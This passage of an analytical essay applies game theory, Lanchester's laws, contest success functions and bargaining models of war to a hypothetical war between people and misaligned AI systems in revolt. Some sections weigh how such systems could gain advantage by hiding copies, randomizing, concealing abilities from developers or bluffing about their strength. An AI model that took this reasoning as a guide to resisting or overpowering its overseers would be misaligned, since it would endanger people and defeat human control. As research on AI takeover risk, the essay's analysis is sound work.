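In a symmetric game, both players have the same options, and if they exchange choices they exchange payoffs. The value of a symmetric zero-sum game is always zero. If the second player copies the first player's probabilities $x$, every gain for the first player is as likely as a loss of the same size. The first player's expected payoff is then $x\cdot Ax = 0$, where $A$ is that player's payoff matrix. The second player can do this whatever $x$ is, so the value cannot be above zero. The first player can copy the second in the same way, so it cannot be below zero.

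Equal players in such a game have equal expectations, but the game need not end in a draw. Two people who toss a coin for everything they own are playing a game of value zero, and one of them will lose everything. Hex also becomes symmetric if the players toss a coin for the first move, and between perfect players that toss decides who wins.

### A certain winner whom nobody can name

Rock-paper-scissors shows that a contest can be sure to have a winner and still be unpredictable. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and two identical choices tie. Suppose two players repeat the game until someone wins a round, and one of them chooses each sign at random with probability one third. Each round is then equally likely to end in a win, a loss or a tie for that player, whatever the other does.

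The chance that the contest is still undecided after $n$ rounds is $(1/3)^n$. After ten rounds that is 1 in 59,049. Endless ties are conceivable, but their probability is zero. The chance that a given player wins in the end is

$$\frac13 + \frac13\cdot\frac13 + \frac13\cdot\left(\frac13\right)^2 + \dots = \frac12.$$

One of two evenly matched opponents will win, but nobody can predict which one more reliably than by tossing a coin. Even a forecaster who knew both players' strategies in full would be right only half the time.

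A person who rolls a die to choose each sign will win half the contests against any machine, however capable. But if the person chooses by habit instead, a good observer can predict some of the choices and gain the advantage.

Randomness also helps ensure that there is a winner at all. If two copies of one program had the same information and used no randomness, they would show the same sign in every round of rock-paper-scissors and never finish.

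### Ismail's impossibility theorem

A die protects people in rock-paper-scissors, but most games are not like that. Mehmet Ismail, an economist at King's College London, has looked for a more general limit on what a machine could do against a person. Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, sets out four premises and argues that they cannot all be true. In the revised text of November 2023 they are:

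- Strategic Unpredictability: the machine cannot perfectly predict the human, who is always free to do something other than what it predicted.
- Access to Machine's Strategy: at every point in the game the human can read the machine's strategy, much as a chess player might consult a chess engine during play.
- Rationality: the human chooses whichever reply to that strategy earns the human the most.
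- Superhuman Machine: a machine exists that does better than the human in at least one game and never does worse in any.

Here, the "better" player is the one with the higher expected total of points when the two play each game in both roles. A superhuman machine must also be able to earn, in every game and against some human strategy, at least what people average when they play each other. Without this condition, a machine could qualify by driving down both players' scores, as long as the human's was no higher than its own.

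Ismail's proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to stop the game or to continue. The total number of points grows with every turn, but whoever stops gets the larger share. With twelve turns, the payoffs are:

| Who stops | First player gets | Second player gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First player, turn 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second player, turn 2 | 1 | 4 |
| First player, turn 3 | 4 | 3 |
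| Second player, turn 4 | 3 | 6 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| First player, turn 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Second player, turn 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Nobody | 14 | 13 |

On turn 12, the second player does better by stopping, which earns 14 points instead of 13. A first player who foresees this will stop on turn 11 and take 12 points instead of 11. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player should stop on the first turn. The two then share 3 points in a game that could have given them 27.

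People seldom play this way. Ismail cites a 2016 review of nearly all published centipede experiments, which found that in games with payoffs like these, people on average stopped no earlier than 40 percent of the way through. Stopping that late in the twelve-turn game gives each player at least 5.3 points on average. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022), a related paper by Ismail, describes many other games where both players can gain from cooperating and people regularly earn more than the standard theory of rational play predicts.

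If the superhuman machine always stops on the first turn, it gets 2 points, which is below the human average. Even if it stops there only a little more than three quarters of the time, it averages less than 5. So it must continue at least a quarter of the time, which means cooperating to some extent. The human reads the machine's strategy and picks the most profitable reply. If the machine has a fixed stopping point, that reply is to stop one turn earlier. The machine cannot predict this, so it cannot stop earlier still. According to Ismail, the human therefore finishes ahead in both roles, which means the machine was not superhuman.

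(The text puts the human average higher, at $0.8m - 0.5$ for a game of $m$ turns, because it counts 40 percent of all the turns as if they belonged to one player. With the payoffs above, the average is $0.4m + 0.5$. This does no lasting damage, but the argument then needs a game of at least twelve turns, while Ismail's proof starts from six.)

### How much depends on reading the machine

Ismail argues that any three of the premises are consistent, so a superhuman machine becomes possible again if people cannot read its strategy. His definitions make this doubtful. A human can always stop at the first opportunity without reading the machine's strategy. Against a machine that always continues, this human scores 2 points to 1 when moving first and 4 to 1 when moving second, for a total of 6 to 2. Under Ismail's formal definition, one player outperforms another if some strategy earns that player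 more than the opponent gets. Taken literally, this means that the human outperforms any machine that ever continues on the first turn, even without reading its strategy.

A human who reads the machine and plays for the most points will beat it 28 to 24. The human wins by four points with or without reading it, but reading it gives each player 22 more points.

Perhaps the definition should instead ask how people do when they play for the most points, as the Rationality premise requires. In that case the machine can escape by randomizing. Suppose that the human moves first, and that the machine will stop at its first chance with probability 0.8 and otherwise never stop. The human can take 2 points at once, or continue to the end and expect

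$$0.8\times 1 + 0.2\times 14 = 3.6.$$

The human's rational choice is to continue, but the machine then earns an average of $0.8\times 4 + 0.2\times 13 = 5.8$. With the roles reversed, the machine can continue on turn 1 and stop on turn 3 with the same probability of 0.8. The human's best reply then earns 5.2 points on average, while the machine gets 5.4. In both roles, the human reads the machine's strategy correctly and makes the best possible reply, but still earns less than the machine.

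In the proof, Ismail assumes that the player with the best reply always finishes ahead. This is true if the machine has a fixed plan other than stopping on the first turn, but it can be false if the machine chooses its stopping point at random, because an opponent who has read its strategy still doesn't know its next move. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, knowing that the machine picks each sign with a probability of one third doesn't help an opponent choose a sign.

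The theorem also requires a game in which both players can gain. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a machine with an optimal mixed strategy has an expected result of at least zero, even against an opponent who has read that strategy. The machine has no reason to take risks to cooperate, so the opponent has nothing to exploit. The centipede experiments reflect this difference, since most people stop at their first opportunity when the total stays constant instead of growing.

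If the machine can predict the human instead, it gains the advantage. It can stop one turn before the human would, or win every round of rock-paper-scissors. Ismail accepts that such a machine might outperform people in every game. An earlier version of the paper, *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022), called the human's unpredictability "Freedom of the Mind" and explained it as a ban on digitally cloning the human brain. The later version recommends controlling access to human data that could make people predictable, and giving selected researchers access to work on superhuman machines.

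In a war, people could not count on either kind of protection. AI systems in revolt would be very unlikely to publish their plans. People might still have a copy of the same model and run it to see what it would do, which is probably the closest real equivalent of Ismail's access premise. But the copy would lack what the rebels had learned since the revolt began, and if the rebels randomized their choices, it could give only probabilities. A neural network trained on records of people's choices in strategic games already predicts such choices better than the leading theories do. Predicting one particular commander is much harder, and the commander could also randomize.

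Even if the proof were sound, it would have little bearing on who would win a war. It would rule out a machine that never does worse than people in any game, which is a far stronger condition than being able to defeat people in a war. A machine could lose every centipede game it played and still win the war, and the theorem places no limit on machines that are merely as good as people.

### Why war is none of these games

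In checkers and Hex, both players can see the whole position, but armies hide their forces and lie about their plans. Zermelo's theorem does not apply when information is hidden, so there may be no winning strategy, and a much better player may still lose regularly. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI agent for an online strategy game in which players have incomplete information about each other. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial. It also beat the two strongest human players, by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, so one of them won about a quarter of the games and the other more than a third. The agent may have lost some of those games through ordinary mistakes, but such mistakes are harder to avoid when a player has to guess at part of the position.

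War also involves chance, such as bad weather or equipment failure. Even if both sides could see everything, the best possible strategy might therefore guarantee only a probability of winning. When the sides are nearly equal, that probability depends on how small advantages add up during the contest, and game theory alone cannot determine it.

The proof that equals have equal expectations requires both sides to have the same options as well as equal strength, but people and machines have different options. Nobody can list every option either, since each side may invent new ones during the war. Adding one rule to Hex is enough to reverse the theoretical winner, and no one enforces a fixed set of rules in a war.

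Nor does a war have to end. The version of chess that Zermelo studied had no rule against repeating positions, so a game could go on forever, as *Cops and Robbers, Game Theory and Zermelo's Early Results* (2014) notes. Repeated rock-paper-scissors avoids this because every round has the same chance of settling the matter. Armies wear out, and a war may become less likely to be decided the longer it lasts. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of a decisive result is one half in the first year, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. The probability that the war is never decided is then

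$$\frac12\cdot\frac34\cdot\frac78\cdot\frac{15}{16}\cdots \approx 0.29.$$

Fighting could continue for as long as anyone liked, and there would still be a 29 percent chance that neither side ever won.

Finally, both sides can lose, as they do in Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) quotes Ismail's remark that "winning" is not well defined in games that are not zero-sum. Amir and Evstigneev offer a definition that covers such games, in which a winning strategy always leaves its user with more than the opponent. By that standard, the first player in the centipede game has a winning strategy of stopping at once, which leaves that player ahead by 2 points to 1. A side left with a tenth of its power stations after a war would also have won if its enemy had only a twentieth, though it might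 be far too weak to impose terms on anyone.

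## Estimating the odds when the sides are close

When two sides are nearly equal, a forecaster may be able to give odds even without being able to name the winner. This requires measuring each side's strength and working out how much a given difference in strength affects the odds. Three simple models of that effect disagree widely. In one, a side that is 10 percent stronger than its opponent is certain to win, while in another it has a 52 percent chance. In the third, its chance depends on how many defeats each side can survive.

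### Lanchester's square law

Lanchester's square law dates from the First World War, when the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov worked it out independently. It describes two forces shooting at each other. Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers of fighters on each side, $a$ the rate at which one of A's fighters puts B's fighters out of action, and $b$ the same rate for B. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

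$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA.$$

The terms $aA^2$ and $bB^2$ therefore shrink at the same rate, so the difference between them stays the same throughout the fight. The fight ends when one side has nobody left, so A wins if $aA^2$ was larger than $bB^2$ at the start. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because a force that is twice as large shoots twice as much, and each of its members is shot at half as often.

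Suppose that 2,000 fighters meet 1,000 of equal quality. The larger side wins with

$$\sqrt{2000^2 - 1000^2} \approx 1{,}732$$

fighters left, or about 87 percent of its force. The smaller side would need four times the quality to draw level. If machines were outnumbered three to one, they would need nine times the quality. Quality here means only how fast a fighter puts enemies out of action, so a machine that thinks 50 times faster than a person does not have 50 times the quality unless thinking is what slows the shooting down.

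With 1,100 fighters against 1,000, the larger side still wins every time, but only about 458 of its fighters survive. The result is certain because the equations leave out luck. To include it, we can assume that casualties happen one at a time, and that the chance of a side suffering the next one equals the enemy's share of all remaining fighters. The larger side's chances of winning are then roughly as follows.

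| Numbers | Chance that the larger side wins |
| --- | --- |
| 11 against 10 | 65% |
| 110 against 100 | 88% |
| 1,100 against 1,000 | over 99.9% |

The advantage is 10 percent in every row, but luck averages out only in a large force, and only if casualties are independent of one another. Identical copies of an AI system share faults, so hundreds might be lost at once, and luck might affect a large army of them nearly as much as a small one.

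Lanchester also assumed that every fighter can reach every enemy and that nobody retreats or brings in reinforcements. For ancient hand-to-hand combat, where a crowd cannot all strike at one man, he had a linear law, in which a side's strength is proportional to its numbers. Under that law, 2,000 fighters would beat 1,000 and have 1,000 left. The linear law also fits blind fire into an area, since more targets in the area mean more accidental hits. People trying to destroy hidden copies of an AI would be in roughly that position. If the machines knew where the people were, the linear law would apply to the people's attacks but not to the machines'.

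The US Army still runs many combat simulations on modified versions of these equations. But according to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), nobody has found empirical support for Lanchester's theory, or for the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers.

### Contest success functions

Economists who study conflict often skip the fighting and use a formula that turns strength directly into a chance of victory. They call it a contest success function. In the most common version, side A's chance is

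$$P(A\ \text{wins}) = \frac{A^m}{A^m + B^m},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are now the overall strengths of the two sides, however one measures them, and $m$ is how decisive the contest is. If $m$ is zero, strength makes no difference and each side has an even chance. As $m$ grows, the stronger side comes closer to certain victory.

A side with a 10 percent advantage in strength has a 52 percent chance of winning when $m = 1$, 55 percent when $m = 2$ and 72 percent when $m = 10$. A forecaster who knew both strengths exactly would still need $m$ to give the odds. Nobody knows $m$ for a war between humans and AI systems, and measuring it would require observing several such wars.

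A high $m$ makes the outcome more predictable only if the strengths are known accurately. Suppose the forecaster's best guess is that the sides are equal, but either could be twice as strong as the other. With $m = 1$, side A's true chance of winning is between 33 and 67 percent. With $m = 10$, it is between 0.1 and 99.9 percent. The forecaster would say 50 percent in both cases, but with $m = 10$ one side might be almost certain to win and nobody could tell which.

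Another version of the formula uses the difference between the strengths instead of their ratio:

$$P(A\ \text{wins}) = \frac{e^{kA}}{e^{kA} + e^{kB}}.$$

With $k = 0.1$, a strength of 11 against 10 gives a 52 percent chance of winning, much as before, but 110 against 100 gives 73 percent. Under the ratio formula, the chance is the same in both cases. A side with no measurable strength can never win under the ratio formula, but under the other formula it has a 27 percent chance against an opponent with a strength of 10. That could matter for AI systems, which might have no army to count and still be able to do harm through other people's computers.

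### A war as a chain of battles

The third model treats a war as a series of battles, each of which moves the front one step toward one side's defeat. Mathematicians know it as the gambler's ruin, after two gamblers who bet one coin at a time until one of them is broke. If a side wins each battle with probability $p$ and both sides start $N$ steps from defeat, its chance of winning the war is

$$q = \frac{p^N}{p^N + (1-p)^N}.$$

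With ten steps on each side, a side with a 52 percent chance of winning each battle has a 69 percent chance of winning the war, and a side with a 55 percent chance per battle has an 88 percent chance. At 52 percent per battle, the war lasts about 95 battles on average. If a single battle decided the war, the same side's chance would be only 52 percent.

This formula has the same form as the contest success function, with the odds of winning a single battle replacing the ratio of strengths and $N$ replacing $m$. A side with a 10 percent advantage and $m = 1$ wins 52.4 percent of its battles. Over a ten-step war, its chance of winning rises to 72 percent, the same as in a single contest with $m = 10$. This suggests that we can guess at $m$, which is otherwise hard to interpret, by asking how many separate setbacks each side could survive. If a single surprise attack could disable either side,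 a war between near equals would be close to a coin toss, while a long war would favor the slightly better side.

The sides may not start equally far from defeat. Write $r = (1-p)/p$, and suppose that a side starts $j$ steps from its own defeat and $k$ steps from its opponent's. Its chance is then

$$q = \frac{1 - r^{\,j}}{1 - r^{\,j+k}},$$

or simply $j/(j+k)$ if the battles are even. Imagine that people win only 48 percent of battles but are fifteen steps from defeat, while the machines are five steps from theirs because they depend on a few chip plants and power stations. People would then win the war 59 percent of the time. If the machines had copies in hiding all over the world, the fifteen and the five might be the other way round.

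This model can't produce a stalemate. It also assumes that the battles are independent and that $p$ never changes, which is doubtful for any army and more so in a war between humans and AI systems. An army is usually weaker after losing three battles, though one that learns quickly from defeat may be stronger. If a side's chance of winning each battle falls from 52 to 48 percent early in the war, its earlier advantage helps it very little.

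### Divided sides

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) applies a generalized version of the gambler's ruin to a political struggle over AI between two groups of people, rather than a war against machines. One movement wants to restrict AI to uses that help workers instead of replacing them, and the other wants no such limits. The "battlefields" are things like strikes, copyright lawsuits and campaigns for regulation, and strength includes money, public support and morale.

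The model makes each side's unity part of the calculation. Suppose that the pro-human movement has split into $j$ equal parts and its opponents into $k$, and that the opponents are $s$ times as strong in total. Each battle pits one part against another, so the pro-human movement wins it with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (sj/k)^{1/R}}.$$

Here $R$ measures how random the battles are, and the formula is a contest success function with $m = 1/R$. A side is defeated when it has lost all its parts, so splitting into more parts makes each one weaker but lets the side lose more of them.

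Splitting lowers a movement's chance of winning against a strong opponent. With $R = 1$ and an undivided opponent twice as strong, the movement has a 33 percent chance of winning if it is united, 24 percent in two parts and 17 percent in three. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is always best when $s$ is large enough. Complete unity may not be best against weaker or more divided opponents. If the opponents are equally strong overall but split into ten parts, a united movement wins 90 percent of the time and a movement split into four parts wins 97 percent, because the united movement loses everything in a single defeat.

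People facing misaligned AI would have the same trade-off, and so would the AI systems. Relying on one central command or one huge data center concentrates a side's strength, but losing it would be enough to defeat that side.

The model can also include a defender's advantage, which raises a side's chance of winning battles on its own ground and lowers it on the enemy's. A large enough advantage keeps pushing the front back toward the middle, so the war lasts longer. If the attacker has the advantage instead, the first few battles matter much more.

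Park and Tegmark then ask when a movement's members would make the effort to unite. Members who are sure of either losing or winning see no point in it. A wrong estimate in either direction can therefore lower the movement's real chance of winning. If enough people believed that machines were bound to win a war, they might give up and make it true, and people sure of a human victory could do nearly as much damage by leaving the effort to others.

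The paper's military examples include Napoleon's Italian campaign of 1796–97, in which 38,000 French troops defeated 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians by fighting the two armies separately. Lanchester's law gives a rough estimate of how much that helped, assuming troops of equal quality. If the 52,000 had fought together, they would have won with about 35,500 left. If Napoleon had met them in two groups of 26,000, one after the other, he would have won with about 9,600 left.

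But dividing the enemy does not always fully explain a victory. In Operation Compass, in the North African desert in the winter of 1940–41, 36,000 British troops routed 150,000 Italians and captured 130,000 of them. For the square law to give that result with forces of equal quality, the British would have had to fight the Italians in at least eighteen separate groups. The British were probably also much better fighters on that occasion, or at least far more mobile, as the paper emphasizes. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since a fair test would also have to include wars that a divided side won.

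Adding up all the world's armies would overestimate the strength of the human side, perhaps by a lot. PoliSciData's *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size* summarizes a model by Kenkel and Ramsay in which allies decide how hard to fight. Each ally has some reason to hold back and let the others do the fighting, so a coalition's strength is not the sum of its members' forces.

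### How well measures of strength have picked winners

All of these models need a measure of strength, and political scientists have tried several on past wars. The standard measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines troops, military spending, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and city population. The capability ratio is one side's share of the two sides' combined score.

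The ratio is a poor guide to who wins. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars. They then used machine learning to build a new score from the same underlying data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times better, though ten times a tiny improvement may still be modest. If strength hardly mattered in war (a very low $m$), no score built from these data could have done much better than the ratio. The ratio therefore did poorly at least partly because it combined the quantities badly.

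Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that gross totals are misleading because a large, poor country spends most of its wealth on feeding, policing and protecting its own people, and has little left over for a war. Beckley therefore measures net resources, which he approximates by multiplying a country's total output by its output per person. China lost the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century even though it had more than twice Britain's output and defense budget, and an army of 800,000 against the 7,000 troops Britain sent. Britain was far ahead on Beckley's measure. Over the past 200 years, net resources have predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes better than gross resources have. Economic development also seems to help in the fighting itself. In hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, richer states consistently outfought poorer ones.

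Another approach is to look at how forces fight. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the standard measures predict military outcomes no better than coin flips. As the Dupuy Institute explains, he sorted existing theories of victory into those based on numbers, those based on technology and those based on force employment, meaning how an army uses what it has. Biddle thought that force employment had received too little attention.

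Biddle starts from the firepower of modern weapons, which by 1914 could kill almost anyone who moved in the open. Armies survive it by spreading out, using cover, moving in small units and firing to keep the enemy's heads down while they advance. Biddle calls this the modern system. Better weapons do relatively little damage to an army that has mastered it, but they may destroy an army that hasn't before its numbers make a difference. Counting tanks therefore overrates an army like Iraq's in 1991, which had good equipment and used it badly, and underrates one like North Vietnam's.

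The 1991 Gulf War also shows how hard it is to estimate casualties in a war, even when the winner is easy to guess. Before the fighting began, analysts, academics and senior officers gave Congress estimates of how many Americans would be casualties. The closest estimate was more than twice the real number, the next closest was six times as high, and most of the others were more than ten times too high.

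Governments that start wars usually know more about their chances than scholars do, and they have strong reasons to estimate them correctly. Yet Lindley and Schildkraut found that the states that started wars won over 70 percent of them before 1900, but only about a third since 1945. Some wars have no winner, so winning a third doesn't mean losing the other two thirds. Still, it is hard to believe that most of these governments knew their chances when they attacked.

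Even sides with large advantages have often lost. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft looked at conflicts since 1800 in which one side had at least five times the other's material power. The stronger side won about 71 percent of them overall, but between 1950 and 1998 the weaker side won 55 percent. Arreguín-Toft explains these results by whether the two sides used the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy aims at the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, aims at the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won 76 percent of the conflicts in which both sides used the same kind, but the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which they used different kinds.

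A contest success function with $m = 1$ would give a side with exactly five times the strength an 83 percent chance of winning. After 1950, the stronger side won much less often than that, so either material power was the wrong thing to measure or outcomes depended heavily on something else. *Deficiency of Disparity*, which examines the Russo-Japanese War and the wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine, supports the second explanation by attributing the results to doctrine, readiness, geography and the ability to send forces where they are needed, which broad totals of national power leave out.

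### Gartzke's error term

The way wars begin may also help explain this poor record. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argued that nobody can reliably predict which crises will become wars. He placed the final step from crisis to war in the error term, the part of a statistical model's result that its variables leave unexplained. He was not trying to predict who wins, but if he is right, past wars are an odd sample for learning about winners.

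War harms both sides, so they would do better to agree in advance on the settlement it would have produced. If both know that one has the stronger army, they can give that side a better deal and avoid the war. The deal therefore reflects everything both sides know, and neither can base its demands on what it doesn't know. Whether a crisis ends in war then depends on some misjudgment peculiar to that case. Gartzke compares a government to an archer who has allowed for everything predictable about the wind but whose arrows still land in different places, for reasons the archer could not have foreseen.

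Gartzke illustrates this with two states that can divide \$100 or fight over it. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting would cost state A \$20 and state B an amount that only B knows. A makes a demand, and B fights if A asks for too much. Gartzke calculated that A's best demand leads to war half the time, so predicting war would be like predicting a coin toss.

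The calculation was wrong. As Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, explain, it left out A's own cost of fighting, which makes A more careful. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $C$ dollars, the chance of war is actually

$$\frac12 - \frac{10}{C}.$$

With $C = 50$ the chance of war is 30 percent, and with $C = 20$ it is zero. Researchers can rarely measure such costs, so they don't know what proportion of crises should end in war if the theory is right. This makes the theory harder to test, and still no one can predict which crises will end in fighting.

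Both states in the example know that their chances are even, so the model doesn't show how anyone could estimate those chances. It is relevant to predicting winners because it suggests which wars get fought. A state that is obviously going to lose will usually give way, so there is no war to record. The wars that do happen would tend to be ones in which the sides were hard to compare. A measure of strength could therefore be quite good at predicting who would win if any two states fought, and still do badly on the wars that states actually chose to fight.

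This must have a limit, because Arreguín-Toft found nearly 200 very unequal conflicts in which the weaker side fought anyway. Even so, a low rate of correct predictions for past wars is weaker evidence against measuring strength than it first appears.

### Applying the record to machines

In a war with people, AI systems would have no territory, no population in the usual sense and no record of past wars. The standard index fails here because AI systems in revolt would own no steel mills and have no cities, so the capability ratio would assign people nearly all the strength, however dangerous the AI systems were. Energy use is the only component of the index with an obvious equivalent, since the power a data center draws limits how many copies of an AI system it can run. Carroll and Kenkel's score would do no better, because its machine learning model was trained only on disputes between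 states.

Beckley's formula also has a problem with population, because it uses output per person and an AI can double its copies in an afternoon. If total output stayed the same, the formula would show the machine side at half its former strength, although it had lost nothing. It still makes sense to subtract what a side spends on supporting its population, which is the idea behind the formula. Machines have no children or pensioners to support, so a larger share of what they produce might be available for fighting. But they would need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and nobody has estimated how much would remain after those costs.

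The role of distance would also need rethinking. The economist Kenneth Boulding observed in 1962 that a country can apply less force the farther it has to send it. This applies to robots, which need fuel and spare parts wherever they go, but barely to an attack over the internet.

Some of Biddle's findings carry over better. He studied wars for the control of territory, but his main point, that how forces are used can matter more than how many there are, doesn't depend on who is fighting. The tactics he describes, which he calls the modern system, assume forces that can hide and scatter, as copies of an AI can but a large data center can't. AI systems might learn these tactics more easily than human armies do, since everything one well-trained copy had learned could be transferred to the others, but nobody has seen AI systems run a land campaign.

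Arreguín-Toft's results may overstate the chance that machines in hiding would beat a stronger human side by indirect means. Many of his weak winners were fighting a distant great power that could give up and go home, as France did in Algeria and the United States did in Vietnam. People who believed they were fighting for humanity's survival would have nowhere to withdraw to, so wearing down their will might not work nearly as well. The same would apply if people were the guerrillas and the machines expected defeat to mean deletion. His warning against assuming that both sides will fight the same kind of war seems the most likely to hold here.

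The lack of any record of AI systems at war may be the largest gap in the evidence. Kaplow and Gartzke (2021), in *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, propose that the uncertainty of a military estimate depends partly on the state being assessed and partly on the strategic environment. Analysts of a foreign army can usually look at its past campaigns, exercises and budget. AI systems in revolt would have none of these, and tests carried out while humans still controlled them might not show how they would behave afterwards.

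Observers would learn only slowly from the fighting which side was better. In the ten-step war again, suppose that the better side wins 55 percent of battles but nobody knows which side that is. If the machines won the first three battles, the chance that they were the better side would rise from 50 to only 65 percent. An observer would need to see one side fifteen battles ahead to be 95 percent sure, but the war ends when either side is ten ahead. Even then, there would be a 12 percent chance that the worse side had won by luck.

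## How disagreement about the odds leads to war or peace

Before fighting, each side would have to estimate its chances of winning. If the two sides agreed about the odds, both would usually do better by settling than by fighting. If each thought itself likely to win, there might be no settlement that both would accept.

### The bargaining model of war

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973 that wars usually begin when countries disagree about their relative strength. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treated war as a failure of bargaining, since some peaceful settlement should always be better for both sides than fighting. Rational governments may still miss that settlement if each knows something about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to lie about it. They may also see a good settlement but reject it because they don't trust each other to keep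 it. The political scientist Robert Powell showed that this lack of trust can cause war even when both sides have perfect information.

Goldstein applies the model to AGI. Let $p$ be the machines' chance of victory and $d$ the cost of war, meaning the share of the disputed resources that fighting destroys. If the two sides fight, the machines can expect $p(1-d)$ of the resources on average and people can expect $(1-p)(1-d)$. Both sides prefer a peaceful split that gives the machines a share $x$ if

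$$p(1-d) \;<\; x \;<\; 1-(1-p)(1-d).$$

With even odds and 20 percent of the resources destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from war, so any split from 0.4 to 0.6 is better than fighting. The width of this range is always $d$, whatever the odds, because what the two sides save by not fighting is exactly what the war would have destroyed. (Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as $(1-p)(1-d)$. With even odds that would also be 0.4, which would leave no range at all.)

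If the two sides were equally matched, people would have to give up much of what they own to reach a settlement. They own nearly everything today, and a side prefers war to the status quo whenever it expects to end up with more by fighting than it has now. AI systems with an even chance of victory would therefore fight rather than accept a tenth of the disputed resources, even if a tenth was far more than they had ever owned.

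### When both sides expect to win

Now suppose each side puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent. Each expects $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ from war and demands at least that much. The demands add up to 1.12, so no split can satisfy both.

A smaller disagreement would leave room for a deal. If the machines put their own chance at $a$ and people put theirs at $b$, the sides have nothing to agree on only when

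$$(a+b)(1-d) > 1.$$

| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Least that each will accept | Sum of the two demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 1.12 |

If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, two equally confident sides can still settle as long as neither puts its chance of winning above 62.5 percent. If both are pessimistic, their disagreement makes peace easier. The more destructive the war would be, the more overconfident the two sides can be and still settle. If both expect war to destroy over half of the resources, they could find a split they prefer to fighting even if each is certain of victory.

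War is most likely when the two sides disagree about who would win, as Gartzke's argument about past wars suggested. If a human–AI war began because both sides expected to win, at least one of them would be wrong, so a general's confidence beforehand would be weak evidence of who would win.

### Why the two sides might disagree

Goldstein gives seven reasons why the odds of a human–AI war would be hard to estimate:

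- Tests of AI ability are imprecise, and nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory.
- The two sides might fight mainly over information and control of the internet, and such conflicts have little track record.
- They have different bodies, so biological and chemical weapons that kill people may do nothing to machines.
- They have never fought each other before.
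- AI systems discover their own strategies during training, and people have little insight into what those strategies are.
- A system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising in a new environment.
- Machines may make decisions in nanoseconds, and it is hard to say how much that would help them.

These are all reasons to be uncertain but, as Goldstein himself objects, uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a deal. If neither side has any idea who would win, both may think the odds are even, and each will then accept 40 percent.

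Knowledge that only one side has is what prevents a settlement. Most of the seven reasons don't give either side such knowledge, since AI systems have no more experience of human–AI wars than people do. The hidden strategies are different because an AI system might know of an ability that its developers never found, and people might have a way of shutting it down that it doesn't know about.

Private knowledge can cause a war even if both sides reason correctly. Suppose the machines are either strong, with a 70 percent chance of victory, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. The machines know which they are, but people think the two are equally likely. People make one final offer, and war again destroys 20 percent.

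Strong machines will accept 0.56 or more, and weak ones 0.24 or more. If people offer 0.56, they avoid war for certain and keep 0.44. If they offer 0.24, weak machines accept and people keep 0.76, but strong machines fight and people can expect only 0.24. The low offer gives people 0.5 on average, which is better than 0.44, so they make it, and it leads to war half the time. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* list this trade-off between risk and return among the effects of private information.

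People can't solve the problem by asking the machines how strong they are. Weak machines that passed themselves off as strong would get 0.56 instead of 0.24, so people can't trust what the machines say. Strong machines could prove their strength by showing what they can do, but if their strength depended on a flaw in the power grid's software, people would then repair the flaw.

Bluffing of this kind is one of Goldstein's answers to the objection about shared uncertainty. He expects it to matter more than usual in a human–AI conflict because people would start out knowing so little about the machines. The example supports him, since people who could tell strong machines from weak ones would always make the right offer.

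He also answers that people and AI systems may analyze the same evidence differently. This is possible, but an opponent's confidence is itself evidence. If people think they have a 70 percent chance of winning and find that the AI systems are just as confident of their own chances, each side should wonder what the other knows. The disagreement would survive only if at least one side thought the other was reasoning badly, which might easily happen between two very different kinds of mind.

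Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident. Many doubt that an AI system could ever be a real agent, and they may keep treating AI systems as docile servants after that stops being true. In the example above, people who were certain of victory would demand 80 percent of the resources. The machines would accept the remaining 20 percent only if they put their own chance of winning at 25 percent or less. At true parity, that much human overconfidence would be enough to cause a war, even if the machines judged the odds perfectly. People who don't believe there is anyone to bargain with might not make an offer at all.

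Fighting reveals some of what each side has hidden, so a war that began with a disagreement about the odds could end in a settlement once the two sides' estimates had moved closer. But as in the ten-step war, even a long run of battles may not show which side is stronger.

### Power shifts and preventive war

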